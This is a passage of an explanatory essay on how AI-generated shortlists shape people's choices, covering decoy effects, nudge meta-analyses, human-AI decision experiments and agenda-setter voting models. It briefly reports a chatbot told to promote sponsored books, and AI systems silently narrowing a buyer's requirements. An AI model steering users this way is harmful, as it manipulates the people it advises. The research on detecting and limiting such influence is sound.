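In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding an inferior option can change the choice between two better ones. Suppose roster A gives each nurse three free weekends and requires 40 hours of overtime, while roster B gives two free weekends and requires 20 hours. Some managers would prefer A and others B. The program then adds roster C, with three free weekends and 50 hours of overtime. Roster C is clearly worse than A, since it requires more overtime for the same number of free weekends, but it isn't clearly worse than B. Almost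 nobody chooses C, but adding it can lead more managers to choose A.

This violates an assumption of most earlier theories of choice, that adding an option can't raise the share of one already on the list. It could also let a generator steer the manager's choice, because the longer list appears to offer more choice while making the manager's pick easier to predict.

The decoy effect is unreliable outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that they could produce it when they described products with a few numbers, but generally not when people saw pictures of the products or tried them. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it worked. Huber and his colleagues replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option beats another, and that it shouldn't appear if they already know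 what they want.

That reply narrows the effect considerably, but the effect could still occur when AI gives advice. Inferior options worked best as decoys in comparison tables with two or three numbers per option, and a person who asks for advice often has no settled preference. The table that helps a shopper spot an overpriced sponsored flight may also make her more open to a decoy. The benefit of comparing prices seems much greater than this risk, because she can see the decoy in the table and reject it.

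### How large are these effects, usually?

Order, defaults and wording are "nudges", changes to how a choice is presented that leave people's options and incentives alone. A meta-analysis of more than 200 nudge studies, published in early 2022 and covering over two million people, found an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations. Journals accept striking results more readily than null ones, so the published studies are likely to overstate the effects. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data within months and corrected for this bias, the average fell to about 0.04, and the range of plausible values included zero.

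On the same normal-curve assumption as before, an effect of 0.43 is a difference of about 17 percentage points between two evenly matched options, and an effect of 0.04 is a difference of less than two, so they support very different conclusions about whether presentation matters.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) obtained the complete records of two units that run nudge trials for governments in the United States, including trials with unpublished results. The records covered 126 trials and about 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

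The low figures seem more believable as averages over everything people call a nudge, but they are less useful as estimates for a shortlist. A typical government trial rewrote a letter or email and counted how many recipients did something they could easily have ignored, such as signing up for a programme. Our manager, by contrast, will pick a roster regardless. A slight push can more easily sway a choice between near-equal options than get someone to act at all.

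Maier and colleagues also noted that the results varied so much that some nudges might work well even if the average one does nothing. The Expedia records are probably the best evidence of a nudge that works. The clicks come from tens of thousands of real searches with the order set at random, so a small sample can't have exaggerated the effect. Defaults are harder to judge. Some of them surely work, but the average effect of 0.68 comes from the same kind of literature whose effects shrank so much under correction, and may well be too high.

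### When an AI writes the list

The e-book experiment described earlier comes closest to testing presentation in AI advice with real people choosing. Listing the sponsored books first in a chat made no significant difference, but telling the chatbot to promote them raised their share by about another 34 percentage points, so wording had a much larger effect than order. Some of that gain may come from narrowing the options, though, because a chatbot promoting one book can also leave out its rivals.

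A search page has to describe every result in roughly the same way, and it shows everyone the same descriptions. A chatbot can argue for each option separately and adapt the argument to what the customer has just said about herself. Older studies of ranked lists measured the effect of position when the ranker had not written the text, which is probably why they are a poor guide to how far an AI's presentation can change a choice.

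The order of an AI's list may be arbitrary. A language model can return different brands, or the same brands in a different order, when given the same request twice, so Malthouse and colleagues treat a recommendation as a probability and estimate it from repeated lists. A shopper who always buys the first product on the list might have bought another if she had asked again. Position then supplies some of the bits of selection that the shopper would otherwise have supplied, but it reflects no criterion, as with the shuffled rosters.

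Few people would notice these effects while choosing. The Cornell students saw nothing odd in a page of results shown in reverse order. Parker reports for the British Psychological Society that McDonald's received few complaints when it rearranged the soft drinks on its touchscreen menus, and that it kept the new arrangement.

A hospital could still easily remove most of these effects from its roster program by leaving every roster unticked, showing the same figures for each one and shuffling the order each time. But shuffling gives up the benefit of a good order, which saves people work. Ursu estimates that ranking hotels by how much customers would value them leaves customers better off, largely because they spend less effort searching. That saving matters with 27 hotels on a page, but with five rosters it amounts to a few minutes of the manager's time.

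## What the person's pick adds

To measure what a person's pick adds, researchers need three results on the same task: how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do when they choose from the AI's list. Many studies leave out how well the AI does alone. If people in those studies do better with the list, they may have chosen well from it, or almost anything on it may have been better than what they would have thought of themselves. Comparing people's choices from the list with the AI's results alone gets closer to the value of the pick. In the hospital, that means comparing the rosters the manager picks with the ones the program ranked highest.

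### Fighting fires from a shortlist

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, measured all three with a computer game. The board is a forest of 100 squares, some on fire. On each turn, the player puts out one burning square, and the fire then spreads at random to healthy neighbours, more easily to those with many trees. A burning square left alone burns out after three turns. The player's score is the number of healthy squares left when the fire is out.

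The AI was a neural network that had practised on 150,000 simulated games. On each turn, it estimated the value of putting out each burning square, and the system turned those estimates into a list:

1. Rescale the estimates so that the best square scores 1 and the worst scores 0.
2. Fix a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1.
3. List the best square, along with every other square $a$ whose score $\tilde q(a)$ satisfies

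$$\tilde q(a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

$W$ is a small random boost, typically about 0.01. It makes the players' average result change smoothly with $\varepsilon$, which makes the best $\varepsilon$ easier to find. The system greyed out the other burning squares, and players could not select them.

Suppose five squares score 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.6 and 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the player can choose among the first three. If the second-best square had scored 0.7, the list would have contained only the AI's top-scoring square, leaving the player no choice. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the AI in effect plays the whole game, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can choose any burning square. In between, players have more freedom on turns when the AI gives the leading squares similar scores.

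The researchers recruited 1,600 people to play ten games each, with values of $\varepsilon$ across the whole range. Players did best when $\varepsilon$ was between 0.08 and 0.12, losing 29.65% fewer squares to the fire than people playing freely and 2.31% fewer than the AI alone. For every 100 squares that unaided players lost, the AI alone lost about 72 and players with the list lost about 70. Of the 30 squares saved, the AI alone would have saved 28, and the players' picks saved the other two.

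The person's pick improved results slightly, and a statistical test suggests the improvement was real (p = 0.01). Some of it may still be luck, because Straitouri and colleagues appear to have found the best range of $\varepsilon$ in the same games they used to measure the gain. The best setting also can't do worse on average than the person alone or the AI alone, because both are among the settings.

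On the other hand, the 2.31% probably understates how much skill went into the picks. The list included squares the AI rated below its top choice, so a player who picked from it at random would presumably have done worse than the AI. The players had to make up that loss before they could improve on the AI's result. A fourth group picking at random from the list would have measured that loss, but the experiment didn't include one.

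The AI was given the same board the players saw, so the players had no private information to contribute. Their advantage must have come from making different mistakes from the AI's, as with the doctor and the algorithm that Donahue and colleagues modelled. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a ward manager adds when she has information that the program lacks. Straitouri and colleagues call their task a toy game and recommend tests on real decisions. They also note that their method maximises the average result, so anyone using it where the stakes are high would need to account for safety and fairness as well.

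### Doctors who could ignore the AI

Unlike the players in the fire game, the clinicians in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) could choose options the AI hadn't listed. Two clinicians read each case report, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list with search engines and standard medical references, while the other also had a language model built for diagnosis. The main measure was how often the correct diagnosis was among the first ten listed.

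| Who wrote the list | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 33.6% to 36.1%, depending on the comparison |
| Clinicians with search | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with the AI | 51.7% |
| The AI alone | 59.1% |

The AI clearly helped the clinicians, but if they had copied its list, they would have had the right diagnosis in about one more case in every 14. They lost correct diagnoses either by dropping ones the AI had proposed or by not getting its full list. They may also have added some correct diagnoses of their own, but the figures give only the net loss.

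People's picks were slightly better than the AI's in the fire game but worse in the diagnosis task. One possible reason is that the game limited the damage a player could do. By the AI's estimate, every square on the list was nearly as good as the best one, whereas clinicians could cross out the right disease. But the two tasks differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

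The clinicians' final answer was also a list, so the study measures how well they edit candidates but not how well they would choose a single diagnosis. A written case report also gives the doctor and the AI the same information. At a bedside, the doctor can see how ill the patient looks and ask another question, and her judgement might then be more useful than the AI's list.

### The same adviser for strong and weak businesses

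The strongest evidence that the final pick matters comes from an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random subset of the owners access to an AI assistant built on GPT-4. These owners could ask it about any business problem, and the researchers tracked revenues and profits.

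On average, the assistant made no detectable difference, but its effect differed between owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment and those whose businesses had not. In a later version of the paper, Otis and colleagues report that the weaker performers did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant (about 8% in an earlier version), while the stronger ones may have gained over 15%. The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seemed to come from which advice the owners selected and put into practice.

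If that explanation is right, the chooser had a lot of influence. The same assistant left one kind of owner better off and another worse off, with a gap of about 25 percentage points. Suppose the assistant suggests cutting prices, extending opening hours and finding a cheaper supplier. An owner who understands her costs can see that a price cut would wipe out her margin, and look for a cheaper supplier instead. Another owner might cut prices because that is the easiest to do by tomorrow.

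The explanation is less secure than the random assignment makes it look, because the researchers could randomise who got the assistant but not how good the owners were at business. Weak performers may have had less money or worse locations, which could have made the same reasonable advice harder to carry out. "Selected and implemented" also covers two steps. An owner can pick the best suggestion and then execute it badly, which would be a failure of management, not choice.

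The experiment also had no second AI adviser, so it can't show whether replacing the generator would have mattered even more. Still, it is a field experiment with real money at stake, and it contradicts the general claim that a person's choice among an AI's suggestions is a formality. The main differences from the roster case are that the suggestions varied much more than five legal rosters do, and that the owners knew far more about their shops than they could type into a chat.

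### What the combined experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding the AI improved on people's results when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the AI's results worse when the AI was better.

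Most of those AI systems were not generative. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that searches for new experiments, reads them and updates the analysis automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

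If performance follows a normal curve, a random person with AI would beat a random person without it about 65% of the time. The combination would beat the better of the two partners, the person or the AI working alone, only about 40% of the time. Generative AI has changed what machines can do, but this pattern has held so far.

The second comparison sets a demanding standard, because it assumes that someone already knows which partner is better. A hospital that has just bought a roster program doesn't know this, and might reasonably keep the manager involved until it finds out. Taking the higher of two measured averages also tends to overstate the better scorer's performance slightly, because a partner that was lucky in the experiment is more likely to have the higher average. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed this comparison, since most researchers never tested the AI alone.

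The automated method adds uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand at each stage and regard this only as a sanity check. The experiments also varied greatly, so neither average predicts what would happen on a particular ward.

The updated analysis found better results where the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of the task, even when the comparison was with the stronger partner alone. A shortlist is one way to divide work, so this is mildly encouraging for shortlists. But the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and in many of the pooled studies nobody chose from a list.

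### How often people simply follow

A person who always accepts the AI's suggestion adds nothing, however good her judgement is. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people who screened job applicants. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were matched for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who passed over the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

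The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves, and so controlled how far they leaned towards one group. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Participants who chose mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Leaning towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Leaning against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
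| White applicants only | 100% | 90% |
| No White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants who chose without help favoured neither group. When the recommendations leaned toward one group, participants reproduced the AI's bias to within about a percentage point, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was total, and then only slightly. Distrusting the recommendations gave little protection. Among participants who rated them as poor, recommendations that included no White applicants still lowered the chance of a mostly White selection by about 45 percentage points.

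These figures are alarming for the applicants, but they don't show that people would follow an AI into a bad hire. The four main applicants were equally good by design, so a participant who let the AI break the tie gave up nothing in quality. The harm appears only across many decisions, when one group keeps losing the ties. A better test of judgement is the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. Participants chose that person in 15% of all trials, compared with the 60% that random picking would produce. (The researchers excluded those trials from the results above.)

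People who follow the AI may also make better decisions. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for new products and services, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those who worked alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI also screened better than the group without it, as measured against in-depth expert evaluations.

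The explanations didn't make evaluators more discerning, though, and Lane and colleagues report some evidence that the explanations led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. An earlier version of the study, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, also looked at how closely evaluators engaged with the advice. On objective criteria, those who engaged more closely overrode the AI more often. On subjective criteria, closer engagement with a recommendation to reject made them more likely to follow it. Evaluators can check for themselves whether a proposal includes a prototype, but they have nothing to check the AI's opinion against when judging whether an idea is exciting.

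### When overriding the AI costs more than it saves

Whether a person improves on an AI depends on how well she can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested this by giving people reasoning questions they could discuss with a chatbot. According to Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, participants in one experiment followed the chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

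These two rates are enough for a rough estimate of when such a person improves on the AI. Let $p$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Overriding a right answer always produces a mistake, which costs $0.073p$. Overriding a wrong one gains at most $0.202(1-p)$, if the person then always finds the right answer. The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{0.202}{0.202 + 0.073} \approx 0.73.$$

If the AI is right half the time, the person can raise accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points. If it is right 90% of the time, she lowers accuracy by at least 4.6 points. She is equally perceptive in both cases, but with the better AI she has far more chances to overrule a right answer and far fewer to correct a wrong one. This could explain much of the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, and why the clinicians did worse than the diagnostic model.

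The override rates wouldn't stay fixed in practice, because people adjust how carefully they check. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a company can get worse results from the person and the AI together when it uses a better algorithm. In his experiment, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, and those given a more accurate AI judged the applications less accurately than those given a less accurate one.

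People can also fail to override AI advice when it is almost always wrong. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes an experiment in which researchers asked people about small visual details in films, deliberately choosing questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with access to the AI answered only 9.2% correctly. The AI's answers gave them no sign that they should ignore it. Because the researchers chose the questions this way, the experiment doesn't show how often AI advice is bad.

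### When the pick matters most

A simple model brings these results together. Suppose five options are on the list, and their value to the chooser varies with a standard deviation of $s$. Her judgement of them has a correlation of $\rho$ with their true value. If everything follows a normal curve, the option that looks best to her is on average better than a random one from the list by

$$1.16\,\rho\, s.$$

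If the AI's own ranking of the five options correlates with their true value at $\rho_{AI}$, letting the AI choose gains $1.16\,\rho_{AI}\,s$. The person's pick matters when the options differ a lot and the person can tell them apart better than the AI can, or differently from it.

**Information the AI lacks.** A manager who judges rosters less accurately than the program can still improve the choice if she has information it lacks. Suppose the program's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the value of the rosters. The manager's own ranking, based only on facts the program doesn't use, such as which two nurses refuse to speak to each other, has a correlation of 0.5. Choosing by the program's ranking gains $0.70s$, and choosing by hers gains $0.58s$. If the two kinds of information are independent and she weighs them properly, the correlation rises to $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.78$ and the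 gain to $0.91s$, which is 30% more than the program's ranking achieves alone.

A shortlist makes this kind of knowledge more valuable because, as in the two-score model, the five rosters differ mostly in what the program doesn't measure.

But she gains nothing if she only goes over the same overtime figures that the program has already used, and she may do harm if she treats its agreement as a second opinion. The economist Alex Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. He suggests training AI to concentrate on what the person isn't already looking at. According to MIT research reported in Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ*, a person and an AI can do worse together than either would alone when the overlap is large and the user ignores it. AI help still improved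 overall accuracy in the researchers' test on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas.

**The person's pick adds more when the options differ widely.** When $s$ is close to zero, even a perfect judge adds almost nothing, as with five interchangeable drills or four matched résumés. The Kenyan owners' options differed greatly, since one suggestion could help a business and the next could damage it.

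The rule in the fire game gives people the most freedom where the AI's scores differ least. That works well if the AI's estimates are good. But if a player knew that one burning square was next to a village, and the AI's score counted only trees, the AI might score that square at 0.4 and grey it out, even though the player would consider it the most important. A list limited to options with nearly equal AI scores can leave out the one an informed person would choose over the AI's pick.

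**A disastrous option.** The most useful thing a person does may be to reject a rare disastrous option, and averages can hide this. Suppose that once in 200 lists, the program's top-ranked roster leaves intensive care without a qualified nurse for a night, and that this is 1,000 times as bad as the usual difference between two rosters. A manager who catches half of these cases and picks another roster improves the outcome by an average of $\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000 = 2.5$ times the usual difference per list. That could easily outweigh everything she loses by second-guessing the program on the other 199. If a study counted only how often she chose the best roster, she would appear to make things worse.

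The ward manager has to keep checking the lists, which is difficult. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on AI that fails rarely, unpredictably and expensively. As such systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check them. The ward manager would read 199 harmless lists for every dangerous one, and after a year of monthly rosters she would probably not have seen a failure. The hospital could occasionally add a roster with a known fault to the list and see, before any roster takes effect, whether she picks it.

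## Refusing, asking again and adding options

A ward manager who dislikes all five rosters can refuse them, ask for five more, change the request, or write a roster herself and compare it with the program's. These powers are the main theoretical reply to the claim that the generator determines the outcome. If she can refuse, whoever controls the list has to offer something at least as good as her *outside option*, which is what happens if she rejects the whole list.

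### What a refusal is worth

The protection can be weak. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows this with a model of local budgets. An official, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as voters will allow. He puts one budget to a vote, and nobody else can propose another. If voters reject it, a fallback budget fixed in advance by law takes effect.

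Take a single voter whose ideal budget is \$10 million and who dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is \$4 million, refusing leaves her \$6 million short. She will therefore accept anything up to \$16 million, and the official proposes 16. If the fallback is \$9 million, she accepts nothing above 11. For an ideal budget $b$ and a lower fallback $q$, the limit is

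$$b + (b - q) = 2b - q.$$

The official's power as proposer therefore depends on how bad the fallback is. In both cases the voter ends up no better off than if she had refused. Her right to refuse protects her from anything worse than the fallback, but the official takes all the benefit beyond that.

Romer and Rosenthal draw some odd conclusions. A highway department can get voters to approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition, although the best new bridge under standard cost-benefit analysis would be the same either way. Voters may also be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because the service would then still have some funding if they rejected the official's proposal. And a reform that makes agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years could help an agency whose service nobody wants to lose.

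The official has this much power only if he knows what voters will accept and wants a different outcome than they do. A vendor that minimises the wage bill could be in a similar position. If the manager's alternative is two days of writing a roster by hand, she will put up with a fairly bad list. That alternative gets worse if the hospital relies on the program for years and its staff forget how to write rosters, even if the program never changes.

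Being able to refuse the list helps the manager more when nobody is exploiting it. Suppose the list has five random rosters, and she can write one herself that falls at the 90th percentile of her own ranking. She will refuse the list 59% of the time, and her average result will be the 92nd percentile, compared with the 83rd if she had to pick from the list.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon provided an unusually good test of the setter model. School boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a fallback amount, which depended on the district's finances in 1916. The fallback therefore varied widely between districts, and in some it was too low to keep the schools open.

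In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed about \$211 per student to stay open. Districts with a fallback just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than those with a fallback just above it, after allowing for differences in income and other factors.

Voters also seemed unaware of state grants, which averaged \$229 per student. With the grants included, nearly every district's fallback was above the threshold, so many voters apparently feared a closure that wasn't going to happen. A proposer can gain as much from a fallback that only looks bad as from one that is bad. This is a concern with AI advice, because a user may ask the system that proposes her options what will happen if she does nothing.

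Above the threshold, a 10% higher fallback was associated with proposals about 1.8% higher, whereas the simple model predicts lower ones. A version of the theory with uncertain turnout allows either direction, but that version is also harder to refute.

A change in the law gave better evidence. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set each district's fallback at no less than the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared the two systems in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

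Not every proposer uses this power fully. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) found that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to get more money than voters wanted to spend. In a study of 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley also found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. The model assumes that the proposer takes as much as he can, so it shows what he could get rather than what he will do. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

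### Committing to a rule in advance

The voter with a fallback of \$4 million would do better if she could convince the official that she would reject anything above \$11 million, because he would then propose that amount. But if he proposed \$15 million anyway, refusing would leave her \$6 million from her ideal instead of \$5 million, so she would be tempted to accept.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, worked out how much a binding rule is worth. In their main model, a principal (the person who delegates) asks an agent to search for a solution and announces in advance that she will accept any proposal whose value to her is at least $\theta$ and reject any other. The agent examines $n$ random solutions, each with a value to the principal and a possibly different value to the agent, and proposes one. The principal sees only that one.

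They prove that some threshold always gives her, on average, at least half of what she would get by examining $n$ solutions herself and taking the best. This holds even if the agent's interests are completely opposed to hers. The reasoning is short if values are never negative, a rejection is worth nothing to either side, and ties are so unlikely that we can ignore them:

1. Let $M$ be the highest value to the principal among the $n$ solutions. Choose $\theta$ so that $M$ has an even chance of reaching it.
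2. Half the time, at least one solution qualifies. The agent prefers an accepted proposal to a rejected one, so it proposes a solution that qualifies and the principal gets at least $\theta$. This contributes $\theta/2$ to her average.
3. She may also get more than $\theta$. If a particular solution exceeds $\theta$, there is at least an even chance that no other solution qualifies. The agent then has to propose that one, and she gets the full excess. On average, she therefore gets at least half the amount by which $M$ exceeds $\theta$.
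4. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{her average} \ge \tfrac12\theta + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\max(M-\theta, 0)] \ge \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[M].$$

The principal is guaranteed half in the worst case. Kleinberg and Kleinberg raise this guarantee to about 63% if the two sides' values are independent and continuous. It rises to 74.5% if the principal can also see what a proposal is worth to the agent and demands more from proposals that benefit the agent most.

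A threshold can do far better than half for ordinary rosters. Suppose the program examines 1,000 random rosters and the manager accepts only those in the top 1% of her ranking. At least one roster will qualify in all but about one in 23,000 searches. Even if the vendor proposes the qualifying roster she likes least, she gets one at the 99th percentile or better. The guarantee of half matters more when a few rare solutions are worth much more than the rest.

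Later work covers agents that propose several items at once, such as a package of repairs. According to the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), Banihashem and colleagues showed that the principal can still get a fixed share of the value if every part of a permitted package is also permitted.

The most doubtful assumption for AI advice is that the principal can verify what a proposal is worth to her. The manager can count free weekends, but she can't tell how much a ten-year hospital plan is worth when she reads it. A threshold on how good the plan looks would reward plans for looking good, which is the problem behind siren worlds.

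She also needs to know how good the available solutions tend to be and how many the agent has examined. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that the number examined matters more than the agent's own stake in the proposal. After a year of monthly rosters she could set a sensible threshold from experience, but for a one-off plan she would be guessing. If she sets the threshold too high, she rejects everything, and if she sets it too low, she may get something barely acceptable.

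Finally, the rule has to be binding. A manager whose roster is due on Friday will probably accept one below her threshold on Thursday night. A binding rule matters less with a program that doesn't bargain, since the vendor can build her threshold into the search as a filter. But it matters again if the vendor adjusts the program based on what managers end up accepting.

### Asking again

Several rounds of choice can give the manager much more control than one. If the program divides a million rosters into five groups, lets her choose one, divides that group into five, and so on, nine rounds are enough to single out any roster, because $5^9$ is 1,953,125. Nine unrelated lists of five contain at most 45 rosters. Her choices contribute up to 19.9 bits when the program keeps dividing the group she chose, but at most 5.5 bits when it offers unrelated lists.

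The first arrangement works only if she can tell which group contains what she wants. If she is right 90% of the time in each round, she reaches her favourite only 39% of the time. One early mistake can rule it out for good unless the program lets her go back.

Nine unrelated lists of five do better than the bit count suggests. The best of 45 random rosters is at the 98th percentile on average, compared with the 83rd for the best of five. Extra lists can also limit the harm when the program uses a bad criterion, though a better criterion would help her much more. In the earlier model with 10,000 options and a correlation of −0.6 between the program's scores and hers, one list left her 1.2 standard deviations below average. If she chooses from the program's top 45 instead of its top five, she does about as well as with a random option.

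In Oregon, voters who rejected a budget often got the same proposal again. Voters rejected the first budget in 42 of the 111 districts. The board resubmitted it unchanged in 16 of these and asked for slightly more in three. Only ten boards cut their proposal by more than 2%, yet 25 of the 42 districts passed a budget on the second vote.

Ladha and colleagues found no clear evidence that boards learned from the defeats. They suggest that more people turned out for later votes, and that some opponents changed their minds as the schools came closer to closing. If so, the defeats changed who voted and how they voted more than they changed the budgets. Similarly, a manager who keeps asking for five more rosters without explaining what was wrong may tire before the rosters improve.

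### Who chooses the questions

The program that divides the rosters into groups also decides what to ask her at each step, and the order of the questions can change the answer. Charles Plott and Michael Levine took up this problem when their flying club had to decide which aircraft to own. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

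*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that it appears possible, within a range of circumstances, to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but leaves open how wide that range is. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) adds that the effect was clear in experiments where committee members could hardly talk to each other. A manager who works through the program's questions alone is in a similar position, though she could ask a colleague.

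The order of questions can also steer one person whose preferences never change. Suppose there are four kinds of roster, which the manager would score as follows if she saw them all:

| | Alternate weekends off | Weekends off in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed night team | 10 | 1 |
| Rotating nights | 6 | 7 |

She doesn't see all four rosters, so she answers each question by how good the rosters in each group are on average. If the program asks about nights first, she chooses rotating nights, which average 6.5 against 5.5. She then chooses weekends in blocks and ends up with a 7. If it asks about weekends first, she chooses alternate weekends, which average 8 against 4, and then the fixed night team, which gives her a 10. A vendor who prefers rotating nights can therefore get them chosen by asking about nights first. She could avoid this by looking at all the rosters before answering, which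 is practical with four but not with a million.

In a group, even a good fallback may not protect voters from a setter who can make one proposal after another. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study the case where each proposal starts from whatever the last vote left in place. They prove that, under a condition that holds in many settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even if the voters think ahead.

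A simpler case with voters who don't think ahead shows how this can happen. Three ward managers have four agency nurses each, and a director wants the nurses for another site. She makes three proposals, and each passes by two votes to one:

| Proposal | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C | Other site | Voting for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| First | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | A and B |
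| Second | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | A and C |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | B and C |

All three wards end up with fewer nurses than they started with, even though a majority of them gained at every step. One manager with settled preferences can't end up worse off like this, because she would accept a change only if it improved on what she already had. So the group results are a reason to worry about committees that use AI to draft successive proposals, but they apply much less to a single person asking for another list.

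### Setting the terms before the search

The manager can also do some of the selecting before the program starts, by setting conditions for it to apply. If she sets three, and half of the million rosters meet each one independently of the others, the conditions rule out seven eighths of the rosters. That is three bits of selection, more than the 2.3 bits she contributes by picking from a list of five.

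A good request can therefore help nearly as much as a perfect pick. In the two-score model, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 improves her result by 1.0, from 1.8 to 2.8, while choosing perfectly from five random options gains 1.16. However, she has to state her conditions before she knows what they will exclude. For example, a traveller who sets a \$200 limit never sees an excellent hotel at \$205.

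The AI may also change the buyer's requirements. In their framework for diagnosing product advice, Hallak and colleagues distinguish the mistake of turning a request for an "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only" from that of recommending a car that breaks a requirement. An AI that reads "winters are harsh" might similarly treat four-wheel drive as essential, although the buyer asked only for a car that can cope with snow, or perhaps only mentioned the weather.

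A condition the AI adds is harder to spot than one it breaks. If it drops the minivans, every car on its list still meets the buyer's request, so checking each car won't reveal the omission. If half the suitable cars were minivans, the AI has made one bit of selection that she meant to leave open. She can ask it to list the requirements and its assumptions before it searches, then correct them. Hallak and colleagues caution that asking for such a structured answer may itself change the recommendation.

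### Adding an option of one's own

Romer and Rosenthal's official has so much power because nobody else can propose a budget. If voters could put forward alternatives, they could hold out for something closer to what the median voter wants. Similarly, a manager who drafts a roster before opening the program ends its monopoly on proposals, because she can use her own draft unless the program's list includes a better one.

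She should be careful about asking the AI to compare the draft with its own suggestions, since models rarely preferred a car from Reddit to the one they had recommended. In a similar test with laptops by Hallak and colleagues, GPT-5.4 preferred the alternative in 11.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 10.2%. The models may have been right to keep their recommendations. But if a model left out an option because it undervalues options of that kind, it will probably undervalue it again in a comparison.

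It is hard to say how often people refuse an AI's options, ask for others or add their own, partly because experiments often don't let them. Players in the fire game could not choose a square that wasn't on the list, and participants in the hiring experiment could not ask for a sixth résumé. The e-book experiment let people take a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, and most did. This shows that people will give up an AI's suggestion when the alternative is good enough, though it may mostly show how little they valued the book. Refusing is harder for someone who needs a roster by Friday and has no such easy alternative.

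### Several generators and separate critics

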